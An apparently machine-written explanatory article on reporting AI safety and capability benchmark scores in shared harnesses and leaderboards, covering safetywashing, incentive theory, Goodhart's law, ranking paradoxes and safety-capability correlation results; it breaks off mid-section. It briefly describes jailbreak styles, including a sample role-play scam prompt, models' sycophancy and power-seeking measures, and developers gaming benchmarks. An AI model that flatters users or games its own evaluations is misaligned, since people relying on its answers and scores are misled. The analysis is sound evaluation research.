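# Safety scores reported alongside capability scores in the same evaluation harness

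## How safety and capability scores came to share one table

A benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Capability benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do, such as passing a law exam or fixing a broken program. Safety benchmarks test whether the model helps with a crime, repeats a popular falsehood, flatters its user or gives way to a trick prompt. In the early years of large language models, researchers mostly ran the two kinds with separate code and reported the results in separate places. Now one piece of software often runs both, and the results often appear in one table or are even combined into one number.

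A shared table is convenient, but some safety tests partly measure general capability, so a developer who trains a bigger model may see its safety scores rise without having done any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. The risk of this happening with a shared table depends a good deal on where the scores come from.

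### Inside an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is software that runs many benchmarks on a model under one protocol and produces comparable scores. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is a simple example of a benchmark.

The harness first inserts each question from the dataset into a prompt template, usually with five solved examples in front. Then it calls the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the harness can either compare the probabilities of the permitted answers or let the model write a response and read the text. A scorer turns that output into a mark. Finally, the harness averages the marks into a benchmark score, and anyone who wants a ranking can average several benchmark scores into a composite.

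Small choices at each step can change the score. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, describes a case in which a model gave the right letter the highest probability of the four options, but its most probable next word overall was "Zygote". A scorer that compares only the four letters marks this correct, while one that checks the generated text marks it wrong. Differences like this gave LLaMA-65B, a Meta model, an MMLU score of 0.637 in one harness and 0.488 in another, on the same questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging over all questions instead of over the 57 subjects shifts MMLU results by several more points.

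The case for a common harness is that scores from one open framework can at least be compared with each other. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites an outside team that measured 65.22% where Google's Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, and says that developers disclose too little about their prompts for anyone to find out why.

A safety benchmark needs prompts, a template and a scorer, just as MMLU does. The harness already handles model connections, logging and averaging. The scorer is the part that differs most from MMLU's. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. Two of these benchmarks match strings of text, and most of the others use a trained classifier or a second language model to judge the answer. The result is still usually a pass rate, which can go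 in the column next to accuracy without further work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on such proportions of yes-or-no results.

Most of the work of adding a test to a harness is in implementing it properly the first time. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a harness themselves, cite researchers who spent many hours implementing and understanding BBQ, a test of social bias. Once someone has written the task, everyone else can run it by adding its name to a list and paying for the computing. Tests in which a model acts as an agent, with tools and a simulated computer, cost more to run. Ready-made tests can still cause problems. When Hugging Face added three to its leaderboard, most models scored below 10 out of 100 on one of them, DROP, and Hugging Face's *Open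 LLM Leaderboard* post describes the investigation into what had gone wrong.

### Four projects

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, archived the first release of its harness in September 2021 as *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021). Most people call it lm-eval. Its developers describe it as an "orchestration" library, meaning that they hold firm views on how to run a given test but deliberately take no position on which tests matter. Its catalogue therefore includes both school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues released version 0.4.12 in May 2026 (*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026), which added four new ways of connecting to models and, among other repairs, corrected the path to the TruthfulQA data.

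*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It applied these seven measures to the same 16 core scenarios where possible, covering 98 of the 112 possible pairs. Earlier evaluations had measured qualities such as toxicity on separate datasets. Liang and colleagues argued that this made them "second-class citizens to accuracy", and that trade-offs are visible only when every measure covers the same use. Joint reporting therefore began, in part, as an attempt to get safety taken seriously.

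HELM's 4,939 runs took $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time, which was affordable by the standards of the field. Several of its seven measures reuse the same test material or alter it slightly. Robustness, for instance, is accuracy on questions with typos added, and fairness is partly accuracy on questions changed to another dialect. Liang and colleagues found that both correlate strongly with plain accuracy, as expected from how they are defined. HELM has since become a family of leaderboards, including one for safety, and Stanford CRFM has added models as recent as GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

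Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard went further and combined safety and capability scores into one number. It began in 2023, when a team at the company tried to reproduce published results and found that the scores came without usable code. The leaderboard was a wrapper around lm-eval and ran on the company's spare computing capacity. It originally ranked models by their average score on TruthfulQA, MMLU and two other capability tests. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report, reports that the average covered six benchmarks by 2024. By then, more than two million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months.

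People soon tuned their models to raise their scores. Biderman and colleagues describe practitioners who fitted their models to the separator marks in particular versions of lm-eval. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* quotes critics who complained that developers were training on TruthfulQA's answers and declaring victory, though it disagrees with most of what those critics say. Hugging Face came to a similar view of the contamination and replaced every test on the leaderboard in June 2024. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on some of the old tests, and that TruthfulQA and a mathematics test had ended up in training data. The six replacements cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. None is a safety test, though the company's stated reasons include no argument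 against having one. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, and its *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived, with over 11,000 models evaluated.

The fourth project, Inspect, came from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which released it as open-source software in May 2024. Inspect has the same parts under slightly different names: a dataset, a "solver" that may be a single model call or a whole agent with tools, and a scorer. A shared collection, Inspect Evals, includes tests of hacking skill and dangerous knowledge alongside ordinary coding and mathematics exams. Although the institute's focus is safety, its harness is also used for capability tests, because anyone worried about misuse needs to know what a model can do.

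### One number, several columns or several documents

These projects publish scores in three ways. The first Open LLM Leaderboard used a composite, the average of six tests. A six-point gain on either TruthfulQA or grade-school arithmetic raises that average by one point, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell which score improved. The scale used for each test also affects its weight. The revised leaderboard set the score for random guessing at zero, so on a two-option test, where guessing earns 50, each raw point above 50 counts double.

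In 2022, HELM put the scores in separate columns. It showed, for example, that a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on a reading test, the third-best result, but 38.9% when the questions contained small disturbances such as typos. An average of the two scores would have looked mediocre and hidden the drop. Separate columns keep that information, although a hurried reader may still sort by the first one.

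A developer can instead publish capability results in a launch announcement and safety results in a separate document, perhaps weeks later. Readers then can't mistake one for the other, but they have a harder time checking that both describe the same version of the model under the same settings. It also becomes easier for the developer to leave detail out of the safety document.

### Five things that go by the name of a safety score

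The contents of a column headed "safety" vary even more than its position. The sample items below are invented, in the style of real tests.

| What the test measures | Invented sample item | Safer result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral or factual knowledge | "I promised to feed my neighbour's cat and went to the beach instead. Was that wrong?" | The correct answer |
| Propensity: what a model tends to do | "I'm sure my business plan is brilliant. Is it?", asked again by a user who doubts the same plan | The same verdict both times |
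| Resistance to attack | A request for a scam email, inside a story about a character who has no rules | Refusal |
| Hazardous capability | "Which of these four functions copies text without checking its length?", as one item in a hacking exam | A low score |
| Over-refusal | "How do I blow up a photo to poster size?" | A helpful answer |

The first row is close to an ordinary exam. ETHICS, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues examine, measures how well a model understands everyday moral norms, but a model may understand a norm and still break it. MACHIAVELLI comes closer to measuring propensity, because it has the model play text adventure games and counts how often it seeks power or does harm. TruthfulQA is hard to classify. It was designed to catch models repeating falsehoods, which sounds like a propensity, but Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* page, which preserves answers from 150 of the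 old leaderboard's models, lists it under "knowledge".

A higher score on a test of hazardous capability is worse, unlike on other tests. The Hugging Face documentation for the revised leaderboard could state that a higher score is better on all its tests, but this would not be true of a hacking exam. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on any technical measure, but one may still judge it more dangerous because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

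The measures in the third and last rows conflict. A model that refuses every request scores 100 for resisting attacks and 0 for avoiding over-refusal, so its plain average is 50, the same as for a model that complies with everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore count a refusal as success on their harmful-request tests and an answer as success on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

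### Rank correlation and the main direction of capability

Whether a safety score adds anything to the capability scores beside it is partly a statistical question, and researchers answer it mainly with two tools.

Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the ranking of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The size of the gaps between the models' scores does not affect it.

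The first principal component is the direction along which a set of scores spreads out most. On a chart with knowledge test scores along the bottom and mathematics test scores up the side, each model is a dot. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long cloud that slopes upward. The component is the cloud's long axis, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score. With twelve tests the chart has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

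All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 31 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 52 | 88 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 44 | 52 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 49 | 64 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 71 |

The capabilities score combines two tests, each rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that a wider spread of marks doesn't give one test more weight. Because the tests broadly agree, the first principal component, the direction along which the models' results vary most, weights them equally. The score is therefore the sum of the two rescaled marks divided by √2. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on both tests, so its score is 2.0. The combined score keeps 85% of the variation in the two tests.

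The capability tests rank the models E, D, B, C, A, and the truthfulness quiz ranks them E, B, D, C, A. Spearman's correlation for *n* models without ties is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only B and D change places, by one rank each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Attack resistance ranks the models B, A, E, D, C, and its correlation with capability is −0.1. In this made-up example, the quiz adds almost no information about the order of the models beyond what the capability tests provide, whereas the attack test adds some.

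Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation. Before computing it, they flip any score on which lower is safer, so a hacking exam that ranked the five models exactly by capability would have a correlation of −1 instead of 1.

Five models are far too few for real use, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation of 0.9 or higher by chance. Adding models fixes this but leaves two other problems. A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good, because a test marked by coin toss would also score near zero. If the correlation is high, the quiz may be measuring general knowledge, or the developers with the most money may be doing more of both capability and safety work.

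## What theory predicts when one scoreboard rewards both

A developer with more money can afford more safety work, but whether it does that work depends on what else the money could earn. A standard economic model of this kind of choice grew partly out of a debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the exam covers. Earlier models of incentive pay mostly gave the worker a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' worry.

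### The multitask model

An "agent" divides effort between two tasks and a "principal" pays for the results. Call the efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ and their cost to the agent *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The principal can't observe effort, only a noisy signal of each task, so the pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α₁ for each unit of the first signal and α₂ for each unit of the second. On average the noise cancels out, and the agent picks the efforts that maximise

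α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).

At the agent's best choice, slightly more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs, so α₁ = *C*₁ and α₂ = *C*₂, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are those extra costs. Suppose both tasks draw on the same staff and computers, so that cost depends only on total effort. An extra hour then costs the same on either task, so *C*₁ = *C*₂, and the agent will work on both only if α₁ = α₂. This is the equal-return condition. If α₁ is higher, the agent gains by moving hours from the second task to the first until the second gets none.

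An employer can't pay a bonus for a task that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without that task, the best contract may pay a flat wage with no bonus for anything. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to check but whose care is not. They assume that people do some work without a bonus, and a bonus for punctuality would pull that effort away from careful work.

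In AI, the agent is the developer, the principal is everyone who relies on the scoreboard, and the pay is the customers, investment and prestige that a good score brings. The model fits only loosely, because nobody can put a developer on a flat wage. Its prediction also depends on whether safety and capability research compete. If either makes the other easier, rewarding one also encourages the other, and the opponents' worry is much weaker.

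### An index that weights capability 0.8 and safety 0.2

With invented numbers, the incentive from a composite score is easy to work out.

| One unit of | Capability score | Safety score | Index (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling work | +3 | +1 | 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 |
| Safety work | −0.5 | +4 | −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 |

If both units cost the same, scaling adds six and a half times as many index points per dollar as safety work. Let *s* be the safety weight. Scaling then adds 3(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 3 − 2*s*, and safety work adds −0.5(1 − *s*) + 4*s*, or 4.5*s* − 0.5. The two are equal when 6.5*s* = 3.5, so *s* is about 0.54. Safety therefore has to count for more than half of the index before a developer who cares only about the index is indifferent between them. Part of the reason is that scaling also adds a safety point, without which the break-even weight would be about 0.47.

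Even 0.54 is optimistic, since customers pay for capability whether or not it is in an index. If each capability point is worth as much to the developer in revenue as an index point is in prestige, scaling brings the higher return at every safety weight, including 1.

The example is too stark because, with constant returns, the developer jumps from all scaling to all safety work as the weight passes 0.54. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the 1991 model to AI benchmarks and let costs rise with the square of effort, so a lab does some of each kind of work that is rewarded. If *a* units of either kind of work cost *a*²/2, the lab in the example does 2.6 units of scaling and 0.4 of safety work. Capability rises by 7.6 and safety by 4.2. With an index of capability alone, the lab would do 3 units of scaling and no safety work, and capability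 would rise by 9 and safety by 3. Adding safety to the index therefore raises safety by 1.2 points and lowers capability by 1.4. Crediting the index with the full 4.2-point rise in safety would overstate its effect more than threefold.

Costs could push the result the other way. Haupt and colleagues estimated, on small open models, what it costs to improve individual test questions. The median cost was 29 times as high for questions where pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) was the cheapest remedy as for those where fine-tuning on example answers was. They infer that a plain average encourages labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. Their questions cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not safety, but much safety training is also fine-tuning. In the example with constant returns, safety work breaks even at a weight of 0.2 if a unit of it costs about 15% as much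 as a unit of scaling. Fine-tuning might well be that cheap, although some of it may be cheap because it teaches little beyond the test.

Haupt and colleagues also derive the best weight for a designer to give a test. For a single test it is *xw*/(*x* + *rn*), where *w* is the test's value to society, *x* is how readily effort raises the score, *n* is the noise in the score and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. A noisy safety test should therefore get a weight below its value to society, which is a problem if a low weight already leaves safety work unrewarded.

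### Goodhart's law

So far a higher safety score has meant a safer model. Goodhart's law describes what happens when that link weakens. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law, called regressional, needs no bad behaviour. A score reflects partly true quality and partly luck, so picking the highest scorer also selects for luck. If half the variation in a safety score is noise, and both true quality and noise follow a bell curve, a model that scores ten points above average is probably only about five points better than average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a score outside the range where anyone has checked what it means. For example,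 more refusals may go with less harm among ordinary chatbots, but we can infer little from this about a model that refuses nearly everything.

Causal Goodhart is closest to the problem of shared scoreboards. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine pupils who take two tests with correlated results. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill changes one of the causes of the correlation, so a pupil's score on one test is then likely to predict the other less well. General capability could play the same part in AI. If it improves both scores on a truthfulness quiz and truthfulness in conversation, scaling will raise both, but the quiz may no longer show which of several equally capable models is more truthful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar case. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic scorer may learn to reward length, and training against that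 scorer produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, the people being measured have their own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A developer can similarly put test questions into the training data, or train a model to refuse anything phrased like the benchmark's prompts. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. If a safety column rests on one or two datasets, a developer would need very little of this training to top it.

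The amount of harm depends on how large the rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that pushing a score too far may be useless or may damage the true goal, and that damage is more likely when the errors are long-tailed. For a safety score, a rare model that passes the test but is very dangerous therefore matters more than the average error.

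### Tests as voters

Anyone who ranks models on several tests at once also faces a problem from the theory of elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. They then apply a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models, no rule for turning the tests' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

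- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every test puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any third model.

HELM and similar leaderboards fail the last condition because they rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a test. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tests rank three models A, B, C, three tests rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A and B each win ten comparisons and tie for first place. Adding a fourth model that loses to B on all nine tests but to A on only six puts B ahead of A, even though no test changes its order of the first three. Majority voting doesn't help here, because A beats B on most tests, B beats C on most, and C beats A on most.

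Developers may also have reasons to supply such third models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a company can benefit from entering a weak model that can't win the main leaderboard but might win a narrower one, such as a ranking of open models.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But averages need a common unit. As Yu and colleagues note, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm, so it isn't obvious how many mathematics points that reduction should be worth.

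Zhang and Hardt measured the relationship between diversity, the extent to which a benchmark's tests disagree about the ranking, and sensitivity, how far the overall ranking can move under changes that should be irrelevant. For averaged benchmarks, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, so it amounts to lowering the test's weight. Across seven averaged benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 on one measure of rank change and 0.77 on another. Across eleven benchmarks based on win rates, where some scores were missing, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

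Hugging Face's leaderboard, which averaged TruthfulQA with capability tests, was among the most diverse and the most sensitive. In the worst case, with extreme changes in weight allowed, a model could move 86% of the way across the ranking. A model could still move 45% of the way when every test kept at least half of its original answers, which corresponds to changing the relative weights by no more than a factor of two.

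A combined safety and capability ranking is stable if the safety tests rank models much as the capability tests do, but then safety hardly affects it. If the tests rank models differently, the choice of weights largely decides which model comes first. A change in weights is then not "irrelevant", because the weight on safety is a judgement about how much safety is worth.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more hopeful. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real test results are more orderly. Using HELM's results on MMLU, they took three measures at a time and checked whether majority voting gave a consistent order. It always did with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. They advise designers to check whether a consistent ranking exists and to publish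 a shortlist if it doesn't. None of their measures concerned safety, but the drop when they mixed accuracy with efficiency suggests that mixing either with safety could also produce inconsistent rankings.

### The case for bundling

The best argument for a shared scoreboard is that the alternative may be a scoreboard for capability alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that one can encourage a task by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it. A leaderboard's maintainers can't change what customers pay for capability, so they can only reward safety. In the worked example, even a weight of 0.2 moved some effort into safety work that would otherwise have received none. Ren and colleagues mention a more drastic version of the argument, that a system optimising some variables pushes the omitted ones to extreme values, but they class it among the intuitive arguments they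 distrust.

Running capability and safety tests under one protocol also exposes trade-offs between them, which was one reason for HELM's design. Capability tests alone can miss these trade-offs, and *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that scoring an AI agent only on finishing its task implicitly rewards unsafe shortcuts. Separate safety tests don't solve this, because their results alone can't show whether an agent stayed safe by achieving nothing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classed 24 of the 40 tests of agents' behaviour it examined as safety-only.

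Someone choosing a model may never open a separate safety document but will probably notice a safety score listed beside the capability scores, which gives a developer with a poor safety score a reason to improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers some support for this. In its model, developers split investment among several abilities to win as many weighted comparisons as they can. Shared weights can lead them to make similar investments, though a developer with a large enough cost advantage in one area keeps its speciality. Data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, which track preferences and usage, show developers improving more in categories where they trail their rivals. However, the paper's examples of abilities are mathematics, coding and science, and it is less clear that buyers would penalise a poor safety score in the same way.

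### The case against it

Critics of bundling can accept that measurement attracts effort and still doubt that the effort goes into safety. In the worked example, scaling supplied 2.6 of the 4.2 points of safety improvement. On real benchmarks, how much scaling contributes depends on how closely safety scores follow capability. A shared table makes it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, known as safetywashing, but it also gives careful readers the capability figures they need to discount those gains. Separate documents may not provide those figures.

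Other objections apply mainly to composites. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice is easy to overlook. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths, and finds that they gain more when the stakes are higher and the design process is easier to influence. A company can also do this without changing the published weights, by influencing which questions go into the test. Scoring rules can change rankings too. When *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) capped how much one failed task could hurt a score, six of eight entries changed rank.

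The rule for combining scores also determines whether a good result can make up for a bad one. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, a developer can lose ten points of safety and recover the whole loss with two and a half points of capability. That is hard to defend if the ten points represent help with building a weapon. A harmonic mean would be stricter because it punishes low scores. A model with scores of 90 and 10 and a model with two scores of 50 both have a plain average of 50, but their harmonic means are 18 and 50. A minimum safety score for entry would be stricter still. Each of these rules involves a choice about how much safety matters, though a minimum score makes that choice easy to see.

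Reporting safety and capability in separate columns under a shared protocol avoids most of these problems and keeps most of the benefits. But it loses the incentive that a single ranking creates, because buyers can sort by capability and ignore safety. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how buyers and developers behave when they see both scores.

### What each side should expect to see

Rising safety scores won't settle the matter, because both sides predict them. The two views differ on the following points.

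| Evidence | If bundling directs effort to safety | If it mostly relabels capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scores after a scoreboard adds them | They rise faster than capability gains would predict | They rise about as fast as capability gains would predict |
| Models of equal capability | Those whose developers compete on the safety column do better | Competing on the column makes little difference |
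| New questions on the same hazard | Gains carry over | Gains shrink or vanish |
| Rankings by composite score | Leaders are strong on both parts | Some models climb while their safety score falls |
| Which results developers publish | Poor safety scores appear beside good capability scores | Safety tests that scaling doesn't improve tend to go missing |

The second row requires careful interpretation because a developer that values safety may both do more safety work and choose to enter such scoreboards. Comparing the same developers before and after a scoreboard adds safety tests would be more convincing. Theory is least useful for the last row because Haupt and colleagues assume one designer whose benchmark the lab must face, and leave open what happens when labs can pick their benchmarks and decide which scores to disclose.

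## What the 2024 correlation study measured and found

Ren and colleagues were the first to measure, across many tests, how closely safety scores follow capability. They ran dozens of safety benchmarks on open language models and found that around half of the benchmarks ranked the models much as ordinary capability tests do. The newest of those models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, date from spring 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026, so the figures are dated. Later researchers still reuse the method and data.

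### From test results to a correlation

The main analysis covers 26 chat models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ren and colleagues tested each one on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, medical exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles. They ran most of their tests in lm-eval, so the study is an example of one harness producing both safety and capability scores.

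They rescaled the results as in the five-model example earlier, and the first principal component gave each benchmark a weight. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *v*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is

*B*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*v*₁₂.

The component gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores correlate more strongly with the rest, whereas a plain average would weight all twelve equally. The resulting scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the smallest chat model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

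The twelve benchmarks largely agreed, so one number can stand in for them. The component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, it captured 78.3%. When Ren and colleagues recalculated the scores with one benchmark left out at a time, the results mostly changed little, although the chat models' scores shifted noticeably without BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems.

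Next, Ren and colleagues turned every safety score so that higher meant safer and computed its rank correlation with the capabilities score.

As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capabilities score. They estimated compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, for example, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score had a correlation of 96.5%, so the more capable base models in this study nearly always took more computing to train.

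Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that cover similar material. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They call any correlation below 40% low.

### Which safety tests follow capability

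The table gives results for the chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores.

| Area | Test | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% |
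| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Computer-optimised suffixes (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written templates | −31.4% | −15.2% |
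| Jailbreaks | Prompts by an attacking model (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Flattery | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Most of the tests in the top rows correlate with the capabilities score about as strongly as capability tests correlate with one another. This is least surprising for GPQA and QuALITY, which are exams. They count as safety tests here only because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. GPQA is one of the capability tests in the version of the study that Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

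MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people, or a language model standing in for them, like a model's answers. Many researchers call this alignment. But people tend to like competent answers, so a more capable model can rise in these rankings without becoming safer.

The correlation also depended on the scoring rule. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, it was 81.2%. When the chat models wrote their own answers, the share of truthful answers had a correlation of only 32.8%, since even a weak model can stay truthful by declining to comment. The correlation rose to 72.9% when Ren and colleagues multiplied that share by the share of informative answers. Within ETHICS, the correlation also varied by subject. It was 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism and 38.8% for questions about duties.

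A developer can mislead readers by reporting the wrong half of BBQ, a test of social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. The disambiguated questions mainly test reading, because the text contains the answer, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators presented these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google's report on its Gemma models used them as a safety metric. The problem persists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ accuracy ranks 53 models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

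Ren and colleagues measured both GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to those tasks to trip models up. The correlation with capability was 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 61.7% for GLUE, the control, so the alterations did nothing to separate the test from general ability.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to abandon its refusals, also come under "adversarial robustness" but gave different results. Image classifiers showed the same split. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately computed distortions had a correlation of −41.8%.

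Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge of ethics correlates with capability, while propensities may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, because there were plausible arguments on both sides in nearly every area they examined. For instance, robustness could be part of intelligence, or clever systems could have blind spots, just as people fall for optical illusions. No one could have predicted from either argument that AdvGLUE and jailbreak scores would differ so much in their correlation with capability.

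### What a minus sign means

A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A model's safety score rises as it gets more questions wrong. A correlation near −90% was therefore almost inevitable, since capable models know more about most subjects. The correlation doesn't show whether they would share that knowledge with someone who asked.

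The sycophancy result is less predictable and more worrying. More capable models were less likely to give the safer answer, which is the one that doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion. Base models showed nearly the same correlation as chat models, −65.6%, so chat tuning is probably not the main cause. More capable models were also somewhat more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but that correlation was weak, and the correlation with compute was even weaker.

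WMDP scores correlate at −87.5% with capability scores. Because scaling lowers the WMDP score, a developer can't present scaling as safety progress, which is why Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as mostly safe from safetywashing. But the correlation is so strong that WMDP adds little to capability scores for ranking models. It is more useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

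The sign also depends on scoring each measure in the right direction, and the two versions of the study report opposite signs for some measures. In the preprint, the three MACHIAVELLI measures, which cover power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations in text adventure games, have correlations between −46% and −53%. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues give 0.46 to 0.55 and conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale. The sets of models differ slightly, but the correlations are so similar in size that the change of sign suggests one version scored the measures backwards. The correlation for the ambiguous half of BBQ also changes sign for chat models, from −37.3% to 0.29. Neither result is a sound basis for claims about whether scaling makes models safer, although the findings for TruthfulQA, ETHICS, sycophancy and WMDP are similar in both versions.

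### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The arithmetic explains the correlation for calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower scores are better.

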